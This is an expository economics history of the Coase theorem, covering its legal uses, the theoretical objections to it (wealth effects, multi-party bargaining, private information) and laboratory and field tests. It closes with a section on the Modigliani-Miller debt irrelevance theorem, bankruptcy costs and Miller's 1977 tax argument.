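Guido Calabresi, a law professor at Yale, and his students did more than anyone at Chicago to introduce lawyers to the theorem. Calabresi worked on accidents, where the theorem's assumptions plainly fail. Suppose a driver could prevent an accident by spending $50 on brakes, a pedestrian could prevent it only by spending $200, and the expected harm is $120. If the two could bargain at no cost, the driver would fix the brakes whoever was liable, because if the driver weren't liable, the pedestrian would pay the $50 to avoid an expected loss of $120. But they don't meet until the accident. If the pedestrian bears the loss, neither takes precautions, and the expected harm is greater than the cost of the brakes.

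Calabresi therefore wanted the law to place liability on whoever can avoid the harm most cheaply. Under the Coase theorem, the choice of liability rule does not affect the outcome when bargaining is free, so the theorem does not imply this advice. Calabresi also had to assume that bargaining is impossible in these cases and that the law should keep the total cost of accidents low.

In 1972 Calabresi and Douglas Melamed applied similar reasoning to property. The law can require the owner's consent before anyone takes a right, or let people take the right if they pay damages set by a court. Lawyers concluded from their article that requiring consent is better where bargaining is easy, and damages are better where it is difficult.

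Richard Posner, a Chicago law professor who became a federal judge, is the best-known advocate of a more general rule, which says that when bargaining is too costly, courts should give a right to the party who would have ended up with it if bargaining had been free. Coase had given regulators similar advice in 1959, urging them to seek the solution that private property and prices would have produced. Legal scholars use the name "normative Coase theorem" both for this rule for courts and for the advice that laws should make bargaining cheaper. Medema points out that the Coase theorem itself justifies neither, because it does not establish what judges should aim for.

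The theorem has had much less influence on judges than on professors. Medema found only 36 American court opinions that use Coase's reasoning. Posner wrote eight of them and his colleague Frank Easterbrook wrote five. In a dispute between Chrysler and a car dealer, Posner wrote that the two could be expected to negotiate the solution that "maximizes the net benefits of their relationship". But he also allowed that they might not bargain, and thought this justified the court in choosing an efficient remedy itself. Another judge, in a case about emissions trading, remarked that transaction costs "notoriously are not zero". Medema doubts that the theorem determined the outcome of any of these cases.

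### The Clean Air Act

Economists who worked in the 1970s remember colleagues saying informally that the Coase theorem made the Clean Air Act unnecessary. The reasoning was presumably that if cleaner air were worth its cost, the people breathing it would already have paid the polluters to stop. This argument leaves out the theorem's assumption that bargaining is free, which Coase himself had warned might not hold for smoke.

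In 1963, Paul Samuelson attacked the view that Coase had removed the case for government action against smoke, though he added that he did not know whether Coase held this view. Kenneth Boulding similarly complained in 1971 about a "lunatic fringe" of economists who expected to solve everything through "private bargains between smoky railroads and rational dairy farmers". Medema looked for authors who proposed the theorem as a remedy for large-scale pollution in the 1970s but found none, so the evidence for this overreading consists of recollections and opponents' descriptions.

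Critics also feared that the theorem would excuse polluters. Coase treated harm as something that both parties cause, and William Baumol wrote in 1972 that on this reasoning a murder victim "is then always an accessory to the crime". The theorem does not recommend making victims pay. Medema thinks such fears explain why so many economists tried to prove the theorem false when they could have called it irrelevant. They behaved as if admitting that it was valid meant admitting that it applied to real pollution.

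Some authors did apply the theorem boldly to smaller problems. In 1988 Robert Tollison and Richard Wagner used it to argue against smoking bans. They argued that smokers and non-smokers in a restaurant can hardly negotiate with each other, but the owner wants both groups' money and so has a reason to weigh their interests.

### New ranchers and threats

One of the earliest objections was that liability rules affect how many people enter a business in the long run. Calabresi raised it in a footnote in 1965, and David Bramhall and Edwin Mills made the same point about pollution in 1966. In the cattle example, the rancher earns $2 a year if he is liable for the damage and at least $7.50 if he is not. More people should therefore take up ranching in the long run if ranchers are not liable, so the law will affect the number of cattle after all.

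Medema (2014), in *The World(s) in the Model(s)*, follows the dispute that resulted. Calabresi changed his mind in 1968 and argued that the bargaining that removes inefficiency in the short run would also remove it in the long run. Medema remarks that this amounts to using the Coase theorem to prove the Coase theorem. Warren Nutter gave a better answer the same year. According to Stigler, Nutter was flying to Rochester to present a refutation of the theorem when Milton Friedman, sitting next to him, convinced him that the refutation was wrong, so Nutter gave a talk defending the theorem instead.

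Nutter argued that the law changes only the rents of the two plots. Anyone who wants to ranch beside the farm has to rent the pasture, and its owner will charge more if the farmer's payments come with it. The higher rent offsets the payments, so they don't attract new ranchers. This argument works only if somebody owns all the land from which cattle could reach the crops. If the farm bordered an open common, new herders could keep arriving and asking the farmer for money.

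The same condition matters for threats. Stanislaw Wellisz joked in 1964 that under Coase's analysis any activity could be profitable if it was "sufficiently annoying to someone else". If people have to buy the right to cause a nuisance from someone who already owns it, they can't create new nuisances in order to be paid to stop. An existing rancher could still waste money on a threat, for instance by buying a fourth steer. Coase excluded spending "solely to establish a claim" in his 1959 article, but he did not repeat this exclusion in 1960.

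### When the right makes its owner richer

Other critics attacked the invariance claim. Suppose a tenant has $900 a month to spend, and clean air improves the tenant's life as much as 50 percent more money would. A factory next door could stop its smoke with a filter that costs $400 a month.

If the tenant has a right to clean air, the factory would pay up to $400 for permission to smoke. The tenant would need $450, half of $900, so the factory installs the filter. If the factory has a right to smoke, the tenant would pay at most $300 for clean air, because $600 with clean air is as good as $900 without it. That doesn't cover the filter, so the smoke continues. The law determines whether the air is clean, even though both parties are rational and bargaining costs nothing.

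Both outcomes are Pareto efficient, so the efficiency claim still holds. But a judge cannot apply Posner's rule without first assuming who holds the right, because what the parties would have agreed depends on that assumption. F. T. Dolbear showed in 1967 that the problem disappears if the value people place on clean air does not change with their wealth. Coase replied in 1988 that wealth effects are normally too small to matter. That may be true of a rancher and a farmer, but Medema observes that a theorem cannot rest on what is "normally" true. People may also demand more for a right because they already own it, a possibility economists later tested in experiments.

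### More than two parties

Coase's examples involve two parties. Suppose instead that 10,000 households would each pay $10 a month for clean air, and a filter for the factory polluting it costs $60,000 a month. The filter is worth $100,000 a month to the households, but each does best if the others pay for it. If enough of them refuse to contribute, the factory keeps polluting, even if meeting and writing a contract cost nothing. Defenders of the theorem answer that if everyone had complete property rights, the contributors could exclude the others from the cleaner air, but this is physically impossible for most air pollution.

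In 1981 Varouj Aivazian and Jeffrey Callen showed that an efficient agreement may not last even when there are only three parties. In their example, factories A and B pollute a third firm, C. Separately, A, B and C earn $3,000, $8,000 and $24,000. A and B could earn $15,000 by joining together, A and C $31,000, and B and C $36,000. All three together could earn $40,000, which is the efficient outcome. For that agreement to last, each pair must receive at least as much as it could earn by leaving. The three pairs' amounts add up to $82,000 and count each firm twice, so the firms need at least $41,000 in total. They have only $40,000, so however they divide it, two of them can gain by breaking the agreement.

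Coase replied that the firms would eventually see the advantage of a joint agreement, or would sign binding contracts with penalties. Contracts would help, but the firms could trade offers for a long time before signing one, and free bargaining makes this easier. A later analysis by Alex Robson suggests that cases where bargaining fails are the exception. If all payoffs are equally likely, bargaining among three parties succeeds five times out of six.

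### Private information

In the cattle example, the farmer knows how much a steer is worth to the rancher. If he didn't, the rancher could exaggerate that value to get a larger payment. Likewise, if the rancher didn't know the farmer's losses, the farmer could understate them to pay less. In *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading* (1983), Myerson and Satterthwaite proved that no method of bargaining can reliably solve this problem.

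In their model, a seller owns one object, which is worth c to the seller and v to a potential buyer. Each person knows only their own value. In the simplest case, each value is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, whatever the other is. Both people care only about their expected gain, either may refuse to take part, and nobody else contributes money.

Efficiency requires a trade whenever v is greater than c. That happens in half of all meetings, and the average gain is then 1/3, so the expected gain per meeting is 1/6. The proof that they cannot achieve this depends on how much each side must be allowed to keep:

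1. A buyer can always imitate someone with a slightly lower value, get the same deal and keep the difference. So if buyers with value v trade, every buyer with a higher value must gain more as well. Those buyers are a fraction 1 − v of the total, so on average buyers must keep at least 1 − v per trade.
2. Sellers can likewise imitate sellers with higher costs. On average they must keep at least c per trade, because c is the fraction of sellers whose costs are lower.
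3. A trade creates a gain of v − c. Averaged over all trades, this must cover (1 − v) + c, so v − c must average at least 1/2.
4. If people trade whenever v is greater than c, the average is only 1/3. Some worthwhile trades must therefore fail.

The best method excludes the least valuable trades until the average gain per trade reaches 1/2, which means people trade only if v exceeds c by at least 1/4. They then trade in 9/32 of meetings, so 44 percent of the worthwhile trades fail. The expected gain per meeting is 9/64, about 84 percent of the possible 1/6.

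A simple game achieves this. Both people name a price at the same time, and if the buyer's is higher, they trade at the price halfway between the two. With values between $0 and $100, a seller with a cost of $40 does best to ask for $51.67, and a buyer with a value of $60 does best to offer $48.33. They don't trade, although a trade would have gained them $20 in total. An even simpler method is to fix the price at $50 and let each person accept or refuse. Kang and Vondrák (2019), in *Fixed-Price Approximations to Optimal Efficiency in Bilateral Trade*, calculate that this captures 75 percent of the possible gain. An outsider could make every worthwhile trade happen by subsidizing the bargaining, but the subsidy would have to average at least $16.67 per meeting, as much as all the gains from trade.

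This impossibility theorem also depends on assumptions. If everyone knows that the buyer values the object more than the seller does, a fixed price between their two ranges of possible values makes trade efficient. The general proof also requires that every value within each person's range be possible. Without that condition, efficient trade may be possible. For example, if the seller's cost is either $1 or $4 and the buyer's value is either $0 or $3, a fixed price of $2 is efficient. *Efficient Bilateral Trade* (Garratt and Pycia, 2014) shows that efficient trade can also be possible if people's valuations change with their wealth, the same effect that undermines invariance.

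The initial distribution of rights can also decide whether an efficient outcome is possible, which is the opposite of what the Coase theorem claims. Suppose two heirs each own half of a house, and each privately values the whole house at between 0 and 1. Each names a value, and whoever names the higher one buys the other half for a third of that amount. *Myerson and Satterthwaite, "Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading," JET 1983*, a set of lecture notes from Ohio State University, shows that each heir does best to be honest if the other is, and that the house always goes to the heir who values it more. If one heir owned the whole house, no method could guarantee that outcome.

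Who holds the rights can also bias the outcome. McKelvey and Page (2000), in *Status Quo Bias in Bargaining*, found that, under assumptions like these, even the best bargaining method favours the status quo. Pollution is therefore too high when polluters hold the right and too low when their victims do.

### What counts as a transaction cost

Whether these results refute the Coase theorem depends on what "transaction costs" means. Meeting, talking and signing a contract are all free in the game with two named prices. If transaction costs include only these things, they are zero in this game, yet people still miss worthwhile trades, so the theorem is false.

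Defenders can reply that private information is itself a transaction cost. Carl Dahlman defined transaction costs in 1979 as losses due to imperfect information. Douglas Allen went further in 1999 and wrote that these costs "must be those costs that cause the Coase theorem to not apply". Allen's wording makes the theorem true by definition, so no counterexample is possible.

Defenders had answered many earlier objections this way. In 1977 the editors of the *Journal of Economic Theory* announced that work by David Starrett had destroyed the theorem's validity. Starrett had considered a market in which victims sell permission to pollute. A victim that has closed down has no more business to lose, so it can sell unlimited permission at no further cost. As a result, no positive price balances supply and demand. Adam Gifford replied that people who can bargain freely and know everything relevant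 do not need a market price to find a better arrangement. Two other critics, James Marchand and Keith Russell, complained that their opponents seemed to think models "are misspecified when they do not yield the right conclusions".

Some economists even argued that bargaining is efficient however high transaction costs are. They reasoned that these costs are as real as any others, so making a bargain that costs more than it gains would be wasteful. On this view, whatever people have not bargained to change is efficient, including the current level of pollution, so the view is no help in choosing between laws. Invariance also fails, because the size of the herd depends on the law when contracts cost too much.

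Medema accepts a broad definition of costless transacting and tries to state a theorem that is valid under it. His theorem says that if people are rational and transacting is costless, they will allocate resources efficiently no matter who holds the rights at first. Transacting is costless, in his sense, when rights are complete, satisfaction can be transferred between people through payments, and everyone knows everything relevant, including everything about everyone else.

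Invariance needs two more hypotheses. Everyone must be able to afford to pay what a right is worth to them, and people's utility functions must be "uniformly affine", which roughly means that an extra dollar adds the same amount to everyone's utility, however rich they are. That amount may vary with the level of smoke, but it must vary in the same way for everyone. The tenant's utility function violates the second hypothesis, because clean air makes each dollar worth 50% more to the tenant but not to the factory's owner.

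Medema answers the charge of tautology by saying that every provable theorem is one. The conclusion of any theorem does follow from its hypotheses, but this does not fix the problem with Allen's definition. An observer can find out whether two neighbours know each other's costs without first seeing whether they reach an efficient bargain, but under Allen's definition the result is the only evidence of whether transaction costs are zero. Medema's version avoids this by listing what costless transacting involves. It is still open to Robert Cooter's 1982 objection that people may fail to agree on how to divide a gain. Medema believes that full information rules this out, but two stubborn people could know everything about each other and still refuse to compromise.

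### Coase's protests

Coase thought most of this debate missed his point. He wrote nothing new about the bargaining result for two decades after 1960. In *The Firm, the Market and the Law* (1988), he protested that economists had focused on the least important part of his article. He had described a world without transaction costs only to show that taxes on harm were unnecessary under other economists' own assumptions. Medema reports that he considered it pointless to study such a world.

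Coase still cared what became of the theorem. He edited the journal that published Calabresi's and Nutter's defences of it in 1968, and he published his own reply to Aivazian and Callen there in 1981. In 1991 he wrote to Calabresi agreeing with the argument that outcomes are efficient however high transaction costs are.

### Spectrum auctions and pollution permits

Two successful policies draw partly on Coase's work. One came in 1993, when Congress authorized the Federal Communications Commission to auction licences for radio frequencies. Herzel had proposed the idea, but Coase had answered the worry about interference.

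The argument that auctioning licences improves efficiency assumes that resale works badly. If the Coase theorem's hypotheses held, the commission could hand out licences at random, as it did with many cellular telephone licences in the 1980s, and firms would resell them until each licence reached the firm that valued it most. An auction would raise money for the government but would not change who used the frequencies. Resale might work badly, however, and Myerson and Satterthwaite's result gives one reason it might. The winner of a lottery can hold out for a high price by exaggerating what the licence is worth to them. A government with no use for the frequency has no private value to exaggerate, so it can sell to the highest bidder.

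Tradable pollution permits are closer to the theorem. Suppose two power plants each emit 100 tons of sulphur dioxide a year, and the government issues permits for 100 tons in total. Cutting a ton costs $10 at plant A and $30 at plant B. If B receives all the permits, A has to cut its 100 tons, which costs $1,000. If A receives them, it can sell them to B for between $10 and $30 each and still cut its own emissions. David Montgomery proved in 1972 that in a competitive permit market the initial distribution does not affect the outcome. But if fees are $25 per permit sold, they exceed the $20 saved by trading, so the plants do not trade. If A has the permits, B then has to make the cuts, which cost $3,000.

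Robert Hahn and Robert Stavins examined seven permit systems in 2011 and found modest support for invariance. Another study that year found that emissions in the European Union's system correlated with the initial distribution of permits, as they would if trading were costly.

Thomas Crocker, who first proposed trading pollution rights in 1966, acknowledged some influence from Coase but was inspired mainly by work on water markets. Permits also depend on the government in a way that Coase's bargains do not, because the government has to choose the limit, just as it would have to choose the rate of a pollution tax. Trading meets a limit of 100 tons at the lowest cost, but it does not show whether 100 tons is the right limit. In 1990 Congress amended the Clean Air Act, which the Coase theorem had supposedly made unnecessary, to create a national market in sulphur dioxide permits.

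## Testing the Coase theorem, 1982 to 2014

Textbook writers still disagree about whether the Coase theorem has any practical use. Deryugina, Moore and Tol (2021) count six textbooks that present it as a curiosity with little value for real environmental problems. Since the early 1980s, researchers have looked for evidence in laboratories, on ranches and in court records.

### What a test can show

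Medema points out that nobody measures triangles to test Pythagoras's theorem. If a triangle's short sides are 30 and 40 centimetres long, the theorem gives 50 for the third side of a right triangle. If the third side is accurately measured at 51, the corner is about 92 degrees instead of 90. Builders check their corners this way. Likewise, a failed prediction of the Coase theorem shows only that at least one of the theorem's assumptions is false in the place under study.

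Illinois tried to shorten unemployment with $500 bonuses. One programme paid the worker who found a job, and another paid the employer who hired the worker. John Donohue argued in 1989 that under the Coase theorem this difference should not matter, because an employer can share the bonus and a worker can accept lower pay in return for the job. But it mattered a great deal, and many people never collected the money. Workers collected it more often than employers did, and whoever received it kept most of it.

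Robert Ellickson and James Lindgren replied that the programme involved many transaction costs. Both sides had to know about the bonus, and an applicant who offers an employer money for a job may look like a bad hire. Lindgren added that nobody would have to search for a job in a world without transaction costs. The experiment therefore could not test the theorem. It was still useful in practice, because it suggested that a state should offer such a bonus to workers if it wants people to claim it.

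This defence does not rely on Allen's circular definition of transaction costs, because an investigator in Illinois could have asked employers whether they had heard of the bonus. In a laboratory, the experimenter can remove most of the obstacles beforehand.

Hoffman and Spitzer (1986), in *Experimental Tests of the Coase Theorem with Large Bargaining Groups*, list eight assumptions behind Coase's result and accept that it is "true" given all of them. The assumptions include perfect knowledge of each other's profits or preferences, no transaction costs and no wealth effects. The last of the eight is that people will strike mutually advantageous bargains if transaction costs don't prevent it. This assumption is close to the theorem's conclusion, and it is the one a laboratory can best isolate.

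### Students with a payoff sheet

Elizabeth Hoffman and Matthew Spitzer ran their first experiments in 1982 (reviewed in McAdams 1998). Two students, A and B, sat in a room with a sheet that listed seven numbers and how much each number would pay each student. Number 0 paid A nothing and B $12. Number 6 paid A $11 and B nothing. Number 1 paid A $4 and B $10, the highest total on the sheet. A coin toss decided which student could choose the number. The other could offer money to influence the choice, and the experimenters supplied a contract form and enforced any agreement.

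If A wins the toss and the two can't bargain, A should choose number 6. But switching to number 1 would cost A $7 and gain B $10, so both are better off if B pays A an amount between the two to switch. If B wins, B would choose number 0, and both gain if A pays B between $2 and $4 to choose number 1 instead. The theorem therefore predicts number 1 whoever wins the toss.

| Group | Chose the highest total |
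|---|---|
| Two people, full information | 23 of 24 |
| Two people, each shown only their own payoffs | 19 of 20 |
| Three people, full information | 27 of 29 |
| Three people, own payoffs only, one chooser | 19 of 21 |
| Three people, own payoffs only, two choosers | 9 of 15 |

Hoffman and Spitzer had no control group without bargaining. Glenn Harrison and Michael McKee added one in 1985, using a similar design. When they banned payments between the students, none of 12 decisions produced the highest total, compared with 15 of 17 when they allowed payments.

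More than half of the 114 bargains in the 1982 study came within a dollar of an even split. An even split of the $14 gave each student $7, although A could have taken $11 without bargaining. If efficiency depended on such generosity, the results would hardly apply to people who want all they can get. In 1985, however, Hoffman and Spitzer had some students win the right to choose in a game and told them they had earned it. Near-even splits made up 32 percent of these students' bargains, compared with 61 percent among students who were not told they had earned the right. More than 90 percent of the bargains in the 1985 study were still efficient.

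In their 1986 study, Hoffman and Spitzer tested larger groups, and 93 percent of 445 decisions were efficient. In groups of ten and twenty, 98 percent were. Medema puts the success rate under full information in the 1982 and 1986 studies at roughly 95 percent.

Mark Kelman, a law professor at Stanford, objected that nobody in these experiments suffered physical harm, which people may be less willing to trade for money. Coursey, Hoffman and Spitzer (1987) responded in *Fear and Loathing in the Coase Theorem* by adding a harmless but very bitter liquid. Under option 1, student A received $10 and student B nothing. Under option 2, A still received $10 but had to hold the liquid in the mouth for 20 seconds, and B received $20. In a separate experiment, people had valued avoiding the taste at about $4 on average, and the highest estimate from surveys was $15. Option 2 was therefore efficient even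 at $15, and the students chose it in 38 of 40 trials.

However, only 18 of those trials required a bargain. In the other 22, B had the right to choose and could pick option 2 and collect $20, which every B did. The 18 trials are the informative ones because A had the right and B had to pay A to taste the liquid. Sixteen of them ended in option 2, which is still a high rate, but it is based on fewer than half of the trials.

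Hoffman and Spitzer argued in 1986 that a judge or legislator choosing a rule for a dispute among as many as 38 parties should assume that the parties can and will reach an efficient agreement. Anyone who expects bargaining to fail, they wrote, "must bear the burden of proof".

McAdams objects that the experimenters removed obstacles to bargaining by bringing everyone into one room and inviting them to make a deal. Someone who lives beside a noisy dog kennel may never think of offering the owner money, and a group of 38 neighbours would first have to find a time to meet. The students also chose numbers from a sheet, and nobody told them that one of them was harming the other or that the law was on anyone's side. The experiments are good evidence that people who have come together to bargain over known sums of money usually find the best deal, but they don't measure how often neighbours reach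 that stage.

### Bargainers with secrets

In the 1982 experiment, hiding the students' payoffs from each other made little difference when they bargained in pairs, presumably because they could talk and had little reason to lie. Hiding payoffs mattered more in the three-person groups with two choosers, where only 60 percent of groups found the highest total payoff.

In 1988, Stewart Schwab had law and industrial relations students negotiate a labour contract covering wages, holidays, noise and the company's right to move work to a non-union plant. Each student had a secret sheet listing how many points each term was worth. They could discuss their preferences but not show the sheet, and their points counted towards their grades. All 108 contracts included the efficient noise clause, but only 70 had the efficient relocation clause and only 33 had enough holidays. One contract in five was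 efficient in every respect.

Schwab also varied the legal starting point. Some students learned that the company could move work unless the contract forbade it, and others that it could not unless the contract allowed it. This made no significant difference to how often they reached the efficient clause. Invariance held even though efficiency did not, so evidence for one claim is not evidence for the other. Union negotiators did, however, get better contracts when the starting point favoured them, contrary to Schwab's own version of the theorem.

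Myerson and Satterthwaite's impossibility theorem predicts such failures when people have private information. McKelvey and Page (2000), in *An experimental study of the effect of private information*, compared two-person bargaining with and without it. Private information made outcomes significantly less efficient and biased them towards whatever would happen without an agreement. A substantial share of negotiations also broke down. They concluded that for private information "we reject the Coase theorem" in favour of a generalized version of Myerson and Satterthwaite's result.

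If the theorem assumes full information, as Medema's version does, an experiment without full information can't reject it. In an earlier draft of the study, *An Experimental Study of the Effect of Private Information*, McKelvey and Page (1997) wrote only that the Coase theorem "does not predict as well" as the alternative. That wording is better because the data can support a claim about which theorem predicts better when people have private information.

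### Chocolate bars and the endowment effect

In 1990, Daniel Kahneman, Jack Knetsch and Richard Thaler reported an experiment in which bargaining worked for one object and then, with the same people, apparently failed for another. *Experimenting with the Coase theorem* (Mabsout and Radmard, 2020) describes both stages. Thirty-five pairs of students played a simple game. The winner of each pair received a Swiss chocolate bar, and the loser received a token worth $3 to the loser but $5 to the winner. Each pair could gain $2 by trading the token and had no time limit. Twenty-nine pairs traded it, at an average price of $4.09.

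Most losers now had some cash and could offer to buy the chocolate. If winning the game has nothing to do with liking chocolate, the loser should want the bar more than the winner does in about half the pairs, so 17 or 18 bars should have changed hands, but only seven did. If each pair had an even chance of trading, seven or fewer trades would happen about once in 4,000 repetitions. Even if people had failed to agree as often as they did over the tokens, about 14 or 15 bars should have been sold.

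Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler attributed the result to the endowment effect, the tendency to value a thing more highly because one owns it. A person might demand $3 to give up a chocolate bar but pay only $2 to get one. Wealth explained a similar gap in the example of the tenant and the factory, but it can't explain much of this one, because owning a chocolate bar makes a person hardly any richer.

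Mabsout and Radmard argue that the result need not contradict the theorem. If the theorem assumes rational people who know their own tastes, the owners may have violated that assumption by misjudging how much they wanted the chocolate. On another reading, the owners did want the chocolate more once they had it. If an owner demands $3 and the partner would pay only $2, no trade can make both better off, so it is Pareto efficient for the owner to keep the bar.

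This second argument saves the efficiency claim but not invariance, because a partner who had won the bar would have kept it. The experiment therefore suggests that invariance also requires that people's valuations do not depend on who holds the right.

In 2005 Charles Plott and Kathryn Zeiler challenged the evidence, attributing the gap between buying and selling prices to "subjects' misconceptions about the nature of the experimental task". For instance, someone asked for the lowest price they would accept may name a higher one out of habit, as sellers do when they haggle. Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler had tried to rule out another kind of confusion, ignorance of what an object is worth, by leaving price tags on some pens, and subjects were still reluctant to trade.

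Tuba Tunçel and James Hammitt's 2014 analysis of many studies supports a position between the two. The gap is real, but it shrinks as people gain experience, and it is larger for environmental goods, health and safety than for ordinary private goods. Medema concludes that invariance may roughly hold in financial markets, where people regularly trade familiar assets. There is less reason to expect it for the clean air and quiet streets that Coase's critics cared about.

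### Ranchers, farmers and married couples

In 1982, while Hoffman and Spitzer were publishing their first results, Ellickson went to Shasta County, California, to find out how real ranchers and farmers dealt with stray cattle. They cooperated, and the law often made no difference to the outcome, as the theorem predicts. But this was because they ignored the law, not because they learned who was liable and then bargained, as Coase's example might suggest. By local custom, owners were responsible for what their livestock did, whatever the statutes said. The neighbours expected to deal with one another for years, and finding out and enforcing their legal rights would have been expensive.

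The prediction of invariance therefore held, but without the bargaining that the theorem relies on. The result also doesn't show that the outcome was efficient, because a custom that the law doesn't affect can still be wasteful. For instance, it might encourage farmers to plant crops on land that would be worth more for cattle.

The law did matter at the scale of a whole state. In the nineteenth century, California stopped requiring farmers to fence cattle out and instead made ranchers pay for the damage. Kenneth Vogel found in 1987 that crop output then rose significantly, while cattle output rose in some cases and fell in others. Vogel took this as a warning against applying the invariance claim to real disputes, not as a test of the theorem, because bargaining had costs and production was not convex. Hoyt Bleakley and Joseph Ferrie, who studied land use on the Georgia frontier, suggested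 in 2014 that invariance may hold "in the very long run".

The most favourable field evidence comes from divorce, to which Gary Becker, Elisabeth Landes and Robert Michael applied the theorem in 1977. Suppose a divorce is worth $30,000 to one spouse and would cost the other $20,000. If both must consent, the spouse who wants to leave can pay the other to agree. If either can divorce without the other's consent, the spouse who wants to stay married would pay at most $20,000 to prevent it, which isn't enough. The couple divorces under both laws, so removing the consent requirement should not change the divorce rate.

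Many American states made that change, and economists have argued about the effect ever since. Elizabeth Peters found in 1986 that divorce rates did not differ significantly between the two kinds of state, but a 1998 study by Leora Friedberg cast doubt on this. In 2006, Justin Wolfers used a longer data series and found that divorces rose sharply at first but that most of the rise disappeared within a decade. According to Medema, Wolfers's figures imply that the rate should have risen by about 50 percentage points if couples did not bargain at all, whereas it rose by about half a point.

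Wolfers concluded that efficient bargaining is a more useful assumption here than no bargaining. The data on divorce rates support this as a good approximation, but they don't show that the divorces were efficient. A couple can't divide the pleasure of living with their children as they can divide money, and when such satisfaction can't be transferred, the freedom to leave can lead to inefficient divorces. The evidence on women's employment and on how much couples invest in their marriages fits invariance less well than the divorce rate does.

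### After the judgment

In Coase's account of *Sturges v. Bridgman*, the doctor and the confectioner could still have made a deal after the court ruled. Nobody checked whether real litigants make such deals until Ward Farnsworth examined 20 nuisance cases in 1999. He chose disputes that resembled Coase's, seemed easy to negotiate and ended with the court giving a right to one side. He asked the lawyers what happened after the judgment, and none reported any attempt to bargain. They blamed bad feeling between the parties and a reluctance to trade such rights for cash.

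Richard Posner replied that 20 cases were too few, and that the courts may already have given each right to the party who valued it more, which would leave nothing to negotiate. But if judges had given the right to the party who valued it less in only a quarter of the cases, and the litigants had bargained as successfully as Hoffman and Spitzer's students, four or five pairs should have made a deal. The lawyers also thought that the parties would not have bargained if the court had decided the other way, which counts against Posner's explanation, although it was only their opinion about something that never happened.

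The endowment effect could explain the missing bargains. Farnsworth also suggested treating acrimony as a transaction cost, which protects the theorem by broadening the term again. If transaction costs are defined more narrowly, the assumption that failed is the last on Hoffman and Spitzer's list, that people will strike a bargain when both can gain. This assumption held in more than nine out of ten laboratory decisions, where strangers met for an hour to bargain over a few dollars, but apparently not for neighbours who had just fought each other in court.

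This difference undermines the advice that judges should presume bargaining will succeed. Neighbours who bargain easily tend to settle early or never sue, so the disputes that reach a judgment come disproportionately from people who could not agree.

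## Debt irrelevance after 1963: company finance, the courts and bank regulation

The corrected formula of 1963 implied that American companies should borrow almost as much as lenders would allow, but they did not. To find out why, economists dropped Modigliani and Miller's assumptions one or two at a time and worked out how much debt a company would then choose. Most of the modern theory of company finance grew out of this work. Miller later applied the theorem to a savings bank in court, and since 2008 it has been central to a dispute about how much banks should borrow.

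### Bankruptcy and conflicts of interest

Bankruptcy was the obvious cost to weigh against the tax savings from debt. Suppose a company worth 10,000 borrows another 1,000. At a tax rate of 50 percent, the 1963 formula adds 500 to its value. If the new debt raises the chance of bankruptcy by 10 percentage points, and legal fees and disruption in bankruptcy would take a fifth of the company's value, the expected cost is 200. In what economists call the trade-off theory, the risk of bankruptcy grows as the company borrows more, until another loan adds as much in expected bankruptcy costs as it saves in tax.

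The usual estimate at the time was a fifth. Miller's *Debt and Taxes* (1977) traced it to studies mainly of individuals, with some small businesses. The only study of large companies he knew of was Jerold Warner's, which covered 11 railroads that filed for bankruptcy between 1930 and 1955. Their direct bankruptcy costs averaged 5.3 percent of the market value of their securities, and only 1.7 percent for the largest. At Warner's average, the expected cost in the example falls to 53, against a tax saving of 500. Miller compared the theory to a stew made from one horse and one rabbit, because the tax saving was so much larger than the expected cost of bankruptcy.

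Warner had not counted indirect costs, such as customers who stay away. The MIT finance professor Stewart Myers, speaking to Gifford, compared the effect of financial distress on a company with many intangible assets to that of a car wash on a wedding cake. Miller answered such objections by saying that companies could issue income bonds, which pay interest only in years when the company earns it. Few did, so he inferred that the tax advantage of debt must be smaller than it looked. An investment banker had told him that income bonds were rare because they had "the smell of death about them", but Miller thought clever salesmen would have overcome that if enough money were at stake.

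Michael Jensen and William Meckling (1976) dropped the assumption that financing doesn't affect what a company earns. Suppose a company owes 100 and can choose between a project that pays 110 and one that pays either 180 or nothing, with equal chances. The safe project is worth 20 more on average, but shareholders keep only 10 of its payoff after the debt is repaid. The gamble is worth 40 to them, because they get 80 if it succeeds and the lenders bear the loss if it fails. If lenders foresee this, they charge more interest or restrict what the company may do. Selling shares also creates a conflict. An owner who has sold 40 percent of a company pays only 60 cents of each dollar it spends on a nicer office, and so has more reason to spend it. In this theory, the best mix of debt and equity minimizes the total cost of such conflicts.

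Debt can also restrain managers, because they must pay interest with cash they might otherwise have wasted. Jensen used this to explain the leveraged buyouts of the 1980s, in which investors bought companies mostly with borrowed money. Miller found the idea interesting but told Gifford that the gains came from better managers and had "nothing to do with leverage". Carl Ferenbach, whose firm had carried out more than 50 such deals, could not say which had produced the gains, because he gave managers shares and added heavy debt at the same time.

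### Miller's answer on taxes

Miller's own explanation of low debt in 1977 did without bankruptcy costs. Interest escapes the corporate tax, but the lender pays personal income tax on it, often at a higher rate than shareholders pay on their gains. If a company pays out a dollar of profit as interest, the lender keeps 1 − t_B, where t_B is the personal tax rate on income from bonds. If the dollar goes to shareholders, they keep (1 − t_C)(1 − t_S), where t_C is the corporate rate and t_S the personal rate on income from shares. The gain to shareholders from debt of D is therefore

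G = [1 − (1 − t_C)(1 − t_S)/(1 − t_B)] × D.

When t_B equals t_S, the formula reduces to the 1963 result, t_C × D. But suppose the corporate rate is 50 percent and shareholders pay no personal tax. Then a dollar of debt adds 29 cents to the company's value if lenders pay 30 percent, adds nothing if they pay 50 percent, and subtracts 25 cents if they pay 60 percent.

Miller argued that companies would keep borrowing until more debt brought no gain. Say that tax-free municipal bonds yield 4 percent. A company that pays tax at 50 percent can afford to pay lenders up to 8 percent. Universities, which pay no tax, will lend at 4 percent, while someone in the 20 percent bracket wants 5 percent and someone in the 40 percent bracket wants 6.67. Companies keep issuing bonds until the next willing lender is in the 50 percent bracket and wants 8 percent. At that rate, no company can gain by borrowing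 more or less, so there is a right amount of debt for all companies together but not for any one of them. Universities gain the most, because they collect 8 percent on money they would have lent at 4.

He had been puzzled since 1960 that the typical nonfinancial company had about the same ratio of debt to assets in the 1950s as in the 1920s, although the corporate tax rate had risen from 10 or 11 percent to 52 percent. His theory accounts for this because personal tax rates had risen too, which would cancel much of the added incentive to borrow.

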